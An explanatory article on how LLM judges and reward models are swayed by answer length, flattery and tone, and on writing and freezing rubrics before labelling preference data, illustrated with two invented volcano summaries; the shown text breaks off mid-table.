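# Using Rubrics to Keep LLM Judges from Rewarding Length and Politeness

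## What LLM judges do and why length and politeness sway them

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted or trained to score an answer or choose the better of two. Developers use LLM judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and no simple program can grade a summary or a piece of advice the way it can grade arithmetic. Developers also use the judge's choices to rank models and help train new ones, so a judge that picks answers for the wrong reasons does harm beyond a single comparison. For example, an answer can win because it is longer or more polite than the request calls for. One remedy is a rubric, a written list of what a good answer must do, which people finalize before the judge reads any answer and apply unchanged to every comparison.

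### From two answers to a label

In the simplest set-up, the judge reads one request and two answers in a single prompt. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) prints one such prompt in full, taken from an earlier benchmark called CALM. The prompt tells the model to act as an impartial judge and to consider factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It also tells the model not to favour an answer for its position, its length or the name of the assistant. The user's question follows, then the two answers between markers. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with the letter A or B in double brackets, and a script takes the last such letter as the verdict.

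(The prompt pulls in two directions. Longer answers tend to have more depth and more detail, so two of the six factors favour length, and a few lines later the prompt forbids the judge to consider it.)

Other judges write nothing. A reward model reads one request and one answer and returns a number. To get a preference out of two numbers, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry formula, which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give as

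P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = σ(s₁ − s₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the two scores and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73.

Either way, the output is a label that marks the better answer. The request, the two answers and the label make a preference pair, and a collection of these pairs is a preference dataset. Developers use these datasets to train reward models, or train a language model on them directly to make it more likely to produce the chosen kind of answer and less likely to produce the rejected kind.

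Random labeling mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of pairs, but a consistent bias remains, and the trained model can end up more biased than the people who labeled the data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a large preference dataset, and found that when only one answer used a list, human annotators had picked it 65.5% of the time. They then rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness). On average, the feature correlated at +0.36 with the choices of reward models trained on Skywork, and at −0.12 with people's choices on the same pairs. When an LLM judge labels the pairs instead of people, its own biases enter the data through those labels.

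### What a rubric is

The word "rubric" comes from education, where a rubric tells markers what to look for in a piece of work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing outputs. In the paper's account, the criteria are written in ordinary language, the relations between them are explicit, each criterion is separate from the others, and different evaluators can check each one and get the same result.

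Rubrics vary in how finely they divide quality up:

- An overall (or holistic) rubric asks for one judgment of the whole answer, for example a mark out of ten for a summary.
- A dimension-by-dimension (analytic) rubric asks for separate marks, say one for accuracy and another for clarity.
- A yes/no (atomic) rubric breaks the standard into small propositions that are either true or false of the answer. "The summary has at most 60 words" is one.

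Chen and colleagues treat the overall form as a forerunner of the rubric rather than a full example. That seems right here, since a single mark leaves the meaning of "good" up to the judge and doesn't show which meaning it used. The yes/no form works best for requirements with an objective answer. The dimension form records degree, which matters for qualities such as clarity, but it also makes it easier for a pleasant tone to influence the mark.

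### Two answers about volcanoes

In an invented example, the request is "Summarise this article on volcanoes for a seven-year-old in at most 60 words." The article's three main points are why volcanoes erupt, how scientists spot the warning signs, and how old ash turns into good farmland. Answer A has 52 words.

A volcano is a place where melted rock comes out of the ground. The rock melts deep below us and slowly rises. When gas builds up inside it, the rock bursts out. Scientists watch volcanoes every day. If the ground starts to shake, they can warn people nearby to move away.

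Answer B has 130.

> What a wonderful question! It is lovely to see a young reader taking such an interest in our amazing planet. Volcanoes are among the most exciting things in nature. Deep under the ground there is magma, which slowly rises towards the surface. When gas builds up inside it, the magma bursts out of the volcano. Luckily, clever scientists are keeping watch. They use seismometers, and when these show that something is stirring below, they can warn people who live nearby to move away in good time. Volcanoes are helpful too! After many years, the ash that fell on the land turns into rich soil, and farmers can grow plenty of tasty food in it. I hope this helps, and please do ask me anything else you would like to know!

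Both are accurate. A leaves out the farmland. B covers all three points, but it never explains "magma" or "seismometers" and is more than twice the permitted length.

A judge told only to "choose the better answer" can pick A and explain that it keeps to the word limit and uses words a seven-year-old knows, or pick B and explain that it covers the whole article and addresses the child in a friendly, encouraging way. Both explanations are accurate. The instruction doesn't specify whether the word limit matters more than coverage, or whether friendliness counts at all, so the judge has to decide, and it may decide differently on the next pair. For example, it may give coverage more weight when the longer answer is also the more charming one. A sensible-sounding explanation is therefore weak evidence that the stated reasons drove the choice.

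### How much length sways judges

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, the broadest recent measurement of bias in LLM judges, covering twelve kinds. For each kind, the researchers drew 500 preference pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset with human labels. For biases of style, a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) added the feature under test to the worse answer and removed it from the better one, changing as little else as possible. A stronger model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) then re-read each rewritten pair, and the researchers discarded any pair whose better answer no longer looked better, which left 291 pairs for length. Two human annotators checked 100 of the surviving rewrites across seven kinds of bias and found the intended feature in 95% of them and the original order of quality intact in 97%.

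The score, the Bias Sensitivity Rate, is the percentage of pairs the judge got right before the rewriting that it gets wrong afterwards. A rate of 30% for length means that 30% of the judge's correct choices flipped once the worse answer was the longer one. The table gives the rates for eight of the eighteen judges that Zhou and colleagues tested.

| Judge | Length | Flattery and agreement | Confident tone | Emotional tone |
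| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 39.7 | 35.3 | 22.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 8.1 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 9.2 | 11.6 | 6.7 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 14.8 | 10.3 | 8.3 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 13.0 | 11.9 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 26.9 | 17.7 | 10.6 |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 (trained as a judge) | 51.2 | 45.4 | 68.4 | 51.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (reward model) | 12.5 | 10.5 | 7.0 | 6.5 |

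Length is the most damaging of the four in seven of the eight rows. Prometheus was swayed even though it was trained specifically as a judge. Accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't guarantee robustness either. Before the rewriting, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were equally accurate (about 84% over the whole benchmark), but length flipped nearly three times as large a share of o4-mini's correct choices as of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

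The rates probably overstate how much the biases sway the better judges, because a judge that is inconsistent on close answers will sometimes switch from right to wrong even when the rewriting has no effect. Across all twelve kinds of bias, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, a small imbalance. GPT-3.5 Turbo's figures were 1,087 and 118, a gap too large for inconsistency to explain.

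Those judges are also old by now. In October 2026 Lukassen and colleagues tested five 2026 LLM judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. To correct for inconsistent verdicts, they sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the changes that repetition alone produced. The length test used 500 maths and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clear and one muddled. An LLM padded one of the two with redundant sentences. The median 2026 judge picked the clear answer 97% of the time before padding and 98% when the muddled answer was padded. It penalized padding in the clear answer, picking it only 85% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding in both cases. It picked the clear answer 86% of the time before padding, 72% when the muddled answer was padded and 95% when the clear one was.

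It is debatable whether the penalty is itself a bias. Redundant sentences are a fault, but the rival answer was still muddled, and the judges had been told to ignore length.

Two other measurements fit this picture only roughly. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges on the MT-Bench question set, but warns that this result rests on one rubric and one way of measuring length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that model families differed when one answer had extra filler. Three judges favored the longer answer by 0.24 to 0.44, a Claude model slightly favored the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o showed almost no preference. When the shorter answer was instead cut short and missing real content, every judge chose the complete version at least 88% of the time.

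Length bias varies in size and direction from judge to judge. It has clearly shrunk in some strong judges and reversed in others, so anyone who relies on a particular judge has to test that one.

### Why longer answers sometimes deserve to win

That last result, on truncated answers, points to a complication. Longer answers often contain more, and a reader may well want more. Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, try to separate the deserved part of the advantage from the rest. They start from the win rate, the share of requests on which a judge prefers one model's answer to a reference model's answer. They assume that the quality Q a judge perceives in an answer z to a request x has two parts:

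Q(z | x) ∝ D(z | x) + H(z | x).

D is desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and freedom from abuse and does not depend on length. H is information mass, the amount of information in the answer. It is estimated with a measure of entropy and tends to grow with length.

The experiments vary one part while holding the other roughly constant. GPT-4 served as both the judge and the reference model. When Hu and colleagues joined three copies of an answer, tripling its length without adding information, its win rate against the original fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. Asking GPT-4 for comprehensive answers raised the win rate, and asking for brief ones lowered it. This judge therefore favored longer answers when the extra length added information, not for their length alone.

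Human raters also favored longer answers. They preferred the brief answers to GPT-4's standard ones only 10.8% of the time, compared with 16.0% for the GPT-4 judge, and the detailed answers 61.6% of the time, compared with the judge's 65.8%. Corrections that simply subtract the effect of length can therefore move scores away from human preferences. Under one widely used correction, the length-controlled win rate, the brief answers scored 35.2%, more than three times the human figure. Hu and colleagues instead compared each answer with a reference of similar length, and the judge and humans then agreed to within about a point (28.4% and 29.6%, respectively, for the brief answers).

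Some of a trained model's apparent improvement still comes from length. The same team compared Tülu 2, a 70-billion-parameter model, before and after training on preference pairs. After training, its answers were 45% longer, and its win rate was 8.3 points higher against ordinary references and 7.0 points higher against references of matched length.

The split is an assumption rather than a finding, and the numbers are less general than they look because GPT-4 was used on both sides of the comparison. The split is still useful for reading answer B. The sentence about ash and soil adds information that A lacks, and B deserves credit for it. The sentence about a young reader's interest in our amazing planet makes the answer longer without adding anything from the article.

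### Courtesy, warmth, praise and confidence

"Politeness" covers several habits that a judge may treat differently: courtesy (formalities such as thanks or an offer of further help), warmth (a friendly or cheerful tone), and praise for the person asking or for the question. B has all three. It includes a hope that it has helped, a remark that the scientists are clever, and an opening compliment on the question, although the request was an instruction. A confident tone also makes an answer more appealing without making it more correct, though it isn't a form of politeness.

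The evidence that politeness sways judges is strongest for praise. Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote 100 questions that express an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical technique, and had a language model produce a flattering and a plainer version of each answer. Three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flattering version roughly 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models in the same study did not favor flattery more than people did. In JudgeBiasBench, flattery flipped between 8% and 15% of the correct choices made by the four stronger general-purpose judges in the table. However, both tests mix compliments with agreement. A judge may reward "you are absolutely right" because the phrase endorses the user's opinion, so these results may not apply to the volcano request, which contains no opinion.

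JudgeBiasBench tests the effect of confident tone by comparing emphatic wording with hedged wording. The same four judges flipped 6% to 12% of their correct choices, while Prometheus flipped 68%.

Measurements of how warmth affects judges conflict. The emotional-tone test in JudgeBiasBench shows a small bias toward emotional answers in those four judges, between 3% and 8%. Lukassen and colleagues found something close to the opposite. When they had an LLM rewrite the better answer in a cheerful tone, the median 2026 judge kept its original verdict only 56% of the time, compared with 98% when the worse answer was rewritten that way. These judges seem to penalize cheerfulness. JudgeBiasBench could hardly have detected that, because it puts the tone on the worse answer, where penalizing the tone just makes a judge look accurate.

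The newer paper acknowledges a weakness in its result. Rewriting a maths answer to sound cheerful may also make it less clear, and clarity was the original difference between the two answers. The paper adds that tone may matter more when the judge is used to estimate how an explanation would come across to a lay reader. A summary for a seven-year-old is one example.

There is much less evidence on politeness than on length. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) mentions politeness in its definition of tone bias, but none of JudgeBiasBench's twelve categories isolates it, and Lukassen and colleagues tested only cheerful, sad, angry and fearful tones. A phrase like "I hope this helps" plausibly sways some judges, for or against a response, but these studies do not measure by how much.

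### What a word limit changes

When a request sets no length limit, reasonable people can disagree about whether an extra sentence is useful. A limit removes most of that disagreement. This request allows 60 words, and B's first two sentences and its last one contain 36 words of praise and courtesy. Without those sentences, B still has 94 words. A has eight words to spare, so it could open with "What a wonderful question!" and stay within the limit, but B's full opening would put it over the limit at 72 words.

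The word limit also changes how much credit B deserves for its coverage. A good 60-word summary would include the point about farmland, but B fit it in by exceeding the limit. A judge that credits B for coverage and overlooks the limit is rewarding it for ignoring the instruction. The intended audience is another constraint. A judge that values detail might see "seismometers" as a sign of expertise, but most seven-year-olds won't know the word.

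Limits on form can be even stricter. If a user asks for only a number, or for data that another program will read, a "Certainly!" at the start can make the whole output useless.

Warmth can be appropriate. A friendly tone may keep a child reading a summary, and a user can ask for that tone. Politeness bias is a preference for courteous or flattering wording beyond what the request calls for, so a judge must work out what the request calls for before it can recognise politeness bias or length bias.

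## Fixing the criteria before reading the answers

A judge can decide what a request calls for before it reads the answers or while it reads them. The order matters because most requests have many sensible criteria, and no judge will apply them all. A judge that already favors one answer can usually choose a set of these criteria under which that answer wins.

With the volcano summaries, coverage and friendliness favour B, while the word limit and familiar words favour A. A judge who reads the answers first can settle on either set of criteria honestly, and may not even notice having chosen. But someone who writes down "at most 60 words" before seeing either answer can't know which one it will count against.

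### Evidence from hiring decisions

The classic evidence for this comes from three hiring experiments with human participants, reported in *Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005). In the first, participants considered applicants for police chief, a stereotypically male job. Some applicants were streetwise but had little formal education, and others were well educated but less streetwise. Participants favoured men, but they did not rate the men as stronger on either quality. Instead, they saw the job as requiring whichever credentials the man had. In the second experiment, the job was professor of women's studies, which people associate with women, and participants shifted the standard towards the female applicant's credentials.

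The third experiment again used the police chief job, but some participants committed to hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's sex. The discrimination disappeared in that group.

The third result matters most because fixing the criteria early changed the decision, which means the choice of criteria influenced it. The first two results leave open the possibility that participants decided on other grounds and then added criteria to justify the decision. In that case, fixing the criteria early should not have made a difference.

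Part of the human explanation probably doesn't apply to language models. People like to think of themselves as fair, and a respectable criterion lets them keep believing it. A model may not have that motive, but it can produce the same pattern without it. It writes the explanation of its verdict one word at a time, and everything in the prompt, including both answers, influences the next word. If B's friendliness makes "B is better" more likely, it can also make a criterion that suits B more likely.

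Fixing the criteria in advance is also easier to enforce with models than with people. A developer can have one model call write the criteria from the request alone and a second call apply them to the answers. Because the first call doesn't receive the answers, it can't tailor the criteria to them.

Fixing the criteria early also protects less against length and politeness bias than the hiring result suggests. An applicant's sex has no natural place in a list of criteria for a police chief, so participants who didn't know it couldn't tailor their criteria to it. Length and courtesy, however, can enter a rubric before the judge sees any answer. A model that generally favours long, friendly answers may write "gives a thorough explanation in a warm tone" after reading only the request. The criteria in the CALM prompt from the previous section were also fixed in advance, and they included "depth"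 and "level of detail". Fixing the criteria early stops a judge from fitting them to a particular answer, but it doesn't remove a preference the judge applies to every answer. Somebody still has to read the criteria and delete the ones the request doesn't support.

### An early test on models

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, ran an early test of LLM judges using criteria set in advance. Their benchmark, LLMBar, has 419 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. The researchers took 100 "natural" pairs from existing preference datasets and edited them until one answer was objectively better. In the other 319, the "adversarial" pairs, the wrong answer often looks better, with a more polished tone or more detail. In one pair, the instruction is to say what happened in Catalonia on 1 October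 2017. The correct answer is one short sentence about an independence referendum. The wrong one is a paragraph on Catalan culture, the economy and the independence movement that never mentions the vote.

For most of the adversarial pairs, the researchers found or generated an instruction similar to the original, and used an answer to the similar one as the wrong answer to the original. They discarded candidates that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right, then checked the rest by hand. Team members who had not built the pairs agreed with each other on 95% of a sample of the adversarial pairs, so unclear labels can't explain much of the models' trouble with them.

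GPT-4 judged each pair twice, once in each order, under several prompts. Three of them matter here:

- The plain prompt asked for the better answer and nothing else.
- The second prompt added general rules. The judge was to put faithful execution of the instruction ahead of helpfulness and level of detail, to treat anything more or less than the instruction asked for as a fault, and to stay objective.
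- The third kept the rules and added what the paper calls self-generated metrics. GPT-4 first read the instruction without the answers and wrote up to three questions that a good answer should satisfy. It then received those questions along with the two answers.

For the instruction "Give three tips for staying healthy", GPT-4's questions covered whether the answer had exactly three tips, whether the tips were relevant and beneficial, and whether the answer avoided further advice. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy as a percentage.

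| Pairs | Plain prompt | General rules | Rules and own questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answer responds to a similar instruction from the same dataset (134) | 64.2 | 78.7 | 83.2 |
| Wrong answer responds to a similar instruction written by GPT-4 (92) | 76.6 | 86.4 | 89.7 |
| Wrong answer written by GPT-4 to be subtly unhelpful (47) | 76.6 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| Pairs built by hand (46) | 75.0 | 80.4 | 81.5 |
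| Average of the four adversarial sets | 73.1 | 80.8 | 82.0 |
| Natural pairs (100) | 93.5 | 95.5 | 93.0 |

The general rules bring most of the gain, 7.7 of the 8.9 points. The questions add only 1.2. (That average gives each set the same weight, whatever its size. Counting every pair equally gives about 71%, 81% and 83%, which is a little kinder to the questions.)

The questions also lowered accuracy slightly on two of the sets, by about four verdicts out of 94 on the subtly unhelpful answers and five out of 200 on the natural pairs. The first drop makes sense because a wrong answer can pass a literal question. For example, one instruction in that set is "Make up a nickname for me", and the wrong answer offers the nickname "Nickname", which would pass a question such as "Does the output provide a nickname?" A judge given three questions may also check less carefully for anything they leave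 out.

Deciding the criteria first explains less of this result than it seems to. The rules fixed the standard in advance, but they also gave GPT-4 the same standard the researchers had used to label the pairs, which we would expect to help. The result still supports using rubrics, since a rubric is meant to convey a standard. But it doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because no prompt had GPT-4 write its questions after reading the answers.

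The nearest thing to a test of timing is a fourth prompt, which kept the rules but asked GPT-4 to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. Accuracy on the adversarial pairs fell from 80.8% to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues observed that the written reasoning often leaned further towards the answer with the better surface. That is what one would expect if a judge picks its reasons to suit an answer it already likes, though free-form reasoning differs from a list of criteria in other ways too, and models have become much better at reasoning since 2023. (Having the judge record evidence for each criterion before it chooses a winner is a different practice.)

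### Recent judges on the same pairs

LLMBar is still hard for some recent models. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) tested five open-weight judges on it, including a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. With a standard prompt, the majority vote of the five was wrong on 37.1% of the pairs. In 2023, GPT-4 with the plain prompt got about 24% of the 419 pairs wrong. The five are far from the strongest models of 2026, so we can infer little about the best judges from this result.

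The stronger 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested were hard to fool with padding, but the padded answers in that test didn't violate any instructions.

Ba and colleagues also judged every LLMBar pair under three short rubrics. Under the standard rubric, the judge chooses the better or correct response. Under the strict one, any material error of fact or instruction-following is a reason for a response to lose. Under the evidence-first one, the judge checks facts and compliance internally before choosing. In one of their examples, which is close to the volcano request, the instruction is to write an eight-character password, and one of the two candidates has ten characters. A strict rubric ought to help there. But the study uses the three rubrics to measure how much verdicts shift when the wording changes and reports no separate accuracy for each, so it remains unknown whether strict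 wording would have corrected these judges' errors.

### People discover criteria by grading

All of this assumes that someone can write good criteria without seeing any answers. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) gives the main reason to doubt it. The researchers built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a model's outputs, and watched nine practitioners use it. In the sample task, a model had to pick out up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they had to grade some outputs before they could work out what those criteria were. Their criteria changed as a result, which the researchers called criteria drift.

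The drift took two forms. Five of the nine practitioners wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and five reinterpreted the criteria they already had. In one case, the prompt told the model not to extract hashtags as entities, but a practitioner noticed that it sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike". The instruction doesn't make clear whether that is allowed. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the practitioner said.

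That looks like a real discovery, since the instruction was ambiguous all along and it took an output to expose the ambiguity. Another case is harder to classify. Two practitioners had a criterion that the extracted entities must be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output with an exception. After seeing how often exceptions came up, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. The edit alone doesn't show why they changed the criterion. Perhaps "all" had been unreasonably strict, or perhaps they relaxed the criterion to what the model could meet, which is uncomfortably close to what the participants did in the hiring experiments.

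The volcano request could produce both kinds of change. Suppose the first draft of the rubric doesn't mention vocabulary, and a grader adds "explains any technical word" after reading "seismometers" in answer B. The grader thought of this criterion only after reading B, but the request supports it because it specifies a seven-year-old reader. But if the grader softens "at most 60 words" to "reasonably short" because they like B, nothing in the request supports the change.

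Refusing every change to the criteria also causes problems. One of the practitioners twice gave an output a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades, without believing it was bad. A team that never revises its first draft asks its LLM judges to grade this way thousands of times.

### What people add once they have seen outputs

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) studied which criteria appear before and after reading model outputs. They recruited ten experts (five dietitians and five maths teachers) and ten lay users who had received help from a dietitian or a tutor. Each participant worked through three requests. For each one, they wrote criteria for a good response, then read three model outputs and added or revised criteria. Five language models, all from the GPT-4 generation, went through the same two stages.

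The total number of criteria stayed about the same between stages, but their content changed. The table gives the average number of criteria per participant about appearance and encouragement, first among criteria written from the request alone, then among those added or revised after reading the outputs.

| Subject of the criteria | Experts | Lay users | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visual formatting (nutrition) | 0 → 1.4 | 1.8 → 1.6 | 0.4 → 0.2 |
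| Visual formatting (maths) | 0 → 1.8 | 1.0 → 1.6 | 0 → 0.8 |
| Encouragement (nutrition) | 0 → 0.8 | 0 → 0.4 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| Positive support (maths) | 0.8 → 1.4 | 0.2 → 0.8 | 1.0 → 0.6 |

The experts changed their criteria most consistently. None of them wrote a criterion about formatting from the request alone, but they regularly included one after reading outputs with headings and bullet points. Szymanski and colleagues also trace several new criteria about encouragement to outputs that had an encouraging tone. Across all three groups, the later criteria converged on features already present in the outputs. The researchers compare this to overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training data instead of the general pattern.

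These numbers come from five people or models per cell, and some of the additions may be improvements, since encouragement may well help a struggling pupil. But formatting and a pleasant tone are surface features whose influence a rubric is supposed to limit, and here they entered the standard because someone had just seen them.

Reading the outputs also led experts and lay users to add criteria in response to errors and gaps. One output recommended diets that a dietitian considered unsuitable, so she added a criterion that ruled out two diets by name. People often added criteria this way, but the models didn't, and mostly described what the outputs already contained.

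Some of the experts' and models' criteria conflicted over how much an answer should contain. One model's criterion called for the response to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted it to avoid the term "glycemic index". In a task about giving a pupil a hint, a teacher wanted the response to stop after the first step, while a model's criterion called for a breakdown of the next steps. In both cases the model's criterion would reward a longer answer than the expert's would.

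The paper recommends that experts write their criteria before they see any output and, if the budget allows, check them afterwards for omissions and errors. It recommends using models only for the first stage. The paper does not test whether this order makes scores more reliable.

### Criteria drawn from the answers themselves

Some recent systems go the other way and build criteria from the answers on purpose. The strongest evidence against deciding everything first comes from Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*. Their system, OpenRS, has a fixed document that they call a meta-rubric. It doesn't judge answers. It sets out how to write criteria, which kinds to put first and which failures are unacceptable. For each pair, the judge lists the main differences between the two answers, and then uses the meta-rubric to write weighted criteria about those differences. It compares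 the answers on each criterion k and gives a verdict vₖ from −2 to 2. A program outside the judge then computes

s = Σ wₖvₖ / Σ wₖ,

where wₖ is the criterion's weight. A positive s means that the first answer wins.

Jia and colleagues also tried a version that wrote its criteria from the request alone. On RewardBench v2, a broad test of preference judgments, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 86.2%. On the Chinese part of PPE, a collection of human preferences, it fell from 82.3% to 75.5%. When the judge could see both answers but did not explicitly list their differences, it scored 88.9% on RewardBench v2 and 80.6% on the Chinese part of PPE.

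These drawbacks arise because a rubric written from the request alone can test points where the two answers are equally good and miss the one point where they differ.

The results still don't show that criteria written after reading the answers keep a judge from rewarding length and politeness. The PPE labels record what people chose, and people have surface preferences of their own, such as the taste for lists that Bharadwaj and colleagues found among Skywork's annotators. A judge can therefore score higher on such data partly by sharing those preferences. RM-Bench would be a better test because its better answer is sometimes shorter or plainer, but the paper gives no RM-Bench score for criteria written from the request alone. The full system scored 93.0% there, so seeing both answers first at least doesn't make a judge easy to sway with style.

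The judge still sets the weights after reading both answers, and the weights can change which answer wins. Suppose the judge compares the volcano answers, with A first, and gives A +2 for the word limit, +1 for familiar words, −1 for coverage and −1 for friendliness. With weights of 4, 2, 2 and 1, the score is 7/9, or about 0.78, and A wins. With weights of 1, 1, 3 and 2, the score is −2/7, or about −0.29, and B wins. The meta-rubric's guidance on weights limits this freedom. According to the paper's limitations section, a judge may still form an implicit preference when it sets the weights, and the design reduces this risk without removing it.

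OpenRS calls its criteria "adaptive", but it also relies on fixed criteria more than that word suggests. It starts with a meta-rubric written by experts, improves it automatically using about 2,000 labelled pairs separate from the test benchmarks, and then holds it fixed. With the unimproved version, accuracy fell to 85.4% on RewardBench v2 and 74.6% on PPE, slightly lower than when the judge wrote its criteria without seeing the answers. So revising the general principles on separate data and then freezing them helped accuracy at least as much as showing the judge the answers first.

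*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses differences between answers to test a rubric for a whole task and then freezes it. Its invented example is a request to add a column of totals to a spreadsheet. One attempt enters formulas and another pastes in the same numbers as fixed values. A rubric that checks only whether the totals are right scores the two equally, although the pasted values will be wrong as soon as someone edits the data. Comparing the two attempts makes this gap obvious, though it is easy to miss when reading the rubric alone.

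On real spreadsheet tasks, a judge with a RubricCraft rubric passed 29.5% of wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% for a rubric that the same model wrote from the task and the source spreadsheet. Hasanbeig and colleagues credit the advantage to a better drafting prompt and to information from a reference solution. RubricCraft's first drafts did about as well as its finished rubrics, so the result is not evidence that revision works.

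There is less evidence on revision itself. Revising against a single attempt didn't improve the rubrics' coverage of what the tasks required. Revising against attempts from three model families changed 29 of 259 rubrics, including 20 that hadn't changed when revised against the single attempt. On 27 of the revised tasks, coverage of the required fixes rose from 38.5% to 48.6%. AI agents then audited 19 of the changes and judged that 11 improved the rubric, four were neutral and four made it worse. One of those last four made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made, which shows that criteria can drift toward excusing mistakes with no human involved.

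The researchers also tested these revised rubrics on the same outputs that had prompted the revisions, and they don't present the result as a gain on new work. A rubric adjusted to fit a set of answers will tend to look good on those answers.

### Draft, pilot, freeze, label

The two concerns conflict only if the same answers are used both to refine the rubric and to label. People need to see some answers to find the gaps in a rubric, but they don't need to see the ones they are about to label. This suggests a four-step procedure. Each step has some support in the work above, though none of these studies tests the whole sequence.

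1. **Draft from the request.** Someone who knows the subject writes the criteria before seeing any answer. If a model helps, it receives the request and nothing else. Each criterion should point to something in the request or its evident purpose. For the volcano summary, "at most 60 words" and "words a seven-year-old knows" pass easily, and "warm and engaging" needs an argument. The draft also has to settle which criteria take priority, because a judge that can choose the weights later can still choose the winner.

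2. **Revise on a pilot set.** The team collects a small sample of answers, grades them with the draft and changes the draft where it fails.

3. **Freeze.** The team gives the rubric a version number and stops editing it. The frozen version includes the weights, the rules for combining criteria and the exact prompt the judge will receive.

4. **Label unseen answers.** The judge applies the frozen rubric to new answers. The pilot answers stay out of the final data, because they helped to shape the standard.

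The second step requires the most judgment. The pilot answers should come from several models, since in RubricCraft, answers from three model families exposed problems that a single attempt did not. They should also vary in length and tone independently of quality. If every good answer in the pilot set is long and friendly, the team will learn to ask for length and friendliness. Pairs like those in LLMBar, where the more polished answer fails to follow the instruction, are especially useful.

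The team can check the rubric for the defects RubricCraft lists. A criterion may fail answers that fulfill the request, or the judge may be unable to apply it from the answer alone. The rubric may also lack a criterion for a difference that matters. A criterion that every pilot answer passes is only a possible defect, because "accurate" still belongs in the rubric even if all the pilot summaries happen to be accurate.

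The team then needs a rule for which changes to accept, because discoveries and excuses look alike. A workable rule is to accept a change only if it makes sense to someone who has read the request but none of the answers. Adding "explains any technical word" makes sense to that person, but replacing "at most 60 words" with "reasonably short" does not. Additions about tone and formatting deserve the most suspicion because the dietitians and teachers readily picked them up from the outputs. After each change, the team should regrade the whole pilot set so that every answer is held to the same standard.

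There is no established size for a pilot set. One practitioner in the EvalGen study thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 or more examples before choosing criteria, which is a reasonable minimum for a single request. A better sign that the set is large enough is that a new batch of answers leads to no further changes that pass the rule.

Even then the rubric won't be final. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever fully settle, because new models produce new kinds of output. Freezing the rubric only ensures that all answers in a labelling run are judged by the same standard. If a problem that the pilot missed appears during the run, the team notes it for the next version and leaves the current rubric unchanged.

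A preference dataset may contain thousands of different requests, too many to pilot individually. The team can instead freeze a short set of general rules and the instructions a model follows to turn any request into specific criteria. The pilot tests both on a sample of requests. During the labelling run, the model writes criteria for each new request from the request alone, and a program saves them before the judge receives the answers. The best-performing of the three main LLMBar prompts also combined fixed rules for every pair with up to three questions that GPT-4 wrote for each instruction. The small drop on subtly unhelpful answers is a reason to give the judge the general rules as well, and to tell it that the specific questions may not cover everything that matters.

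## Writing a rubric for a constrained request

The user who wants the volcano summary has already stated part of the standard. A rubric writer can work out the rest from the reader's age and from the article, without seeing any answers. (Reading the article first is fine, because it is part of the request.)

### Six criteria for the volcano summary

The user stated one limit outright, and it becomes the first criterion, C1, almost word for word: the answer has at most 60 words.

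The reader's age takes more interpretation. A good answer must use words a seven-year-old can understand. Short sentences, everyday comparisons and a friendly tone can help, but none of them is essential. C2 therefore rules out only technical terms that the answer leaves unexplained, since a child can learn "magma" from an answer that explains it as melted rock under the ground.

C3, C4 and C5 each cover one of the article's three main points, and C6 requires that nothing in the answer contradicts the article.

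The table sets each criterion beside a vaguer version that sounds just as reasonable.

| Criterion | Source | Vague version | What the vague version lets in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C1. At most 60 words | Stated limit | "Concise" | 130 words can seem concise for so much content |
| C2. No unexplained technical terms | Reader's age | "Clear and engaging" | Exclamation marks and a cheerful tone are engaging |
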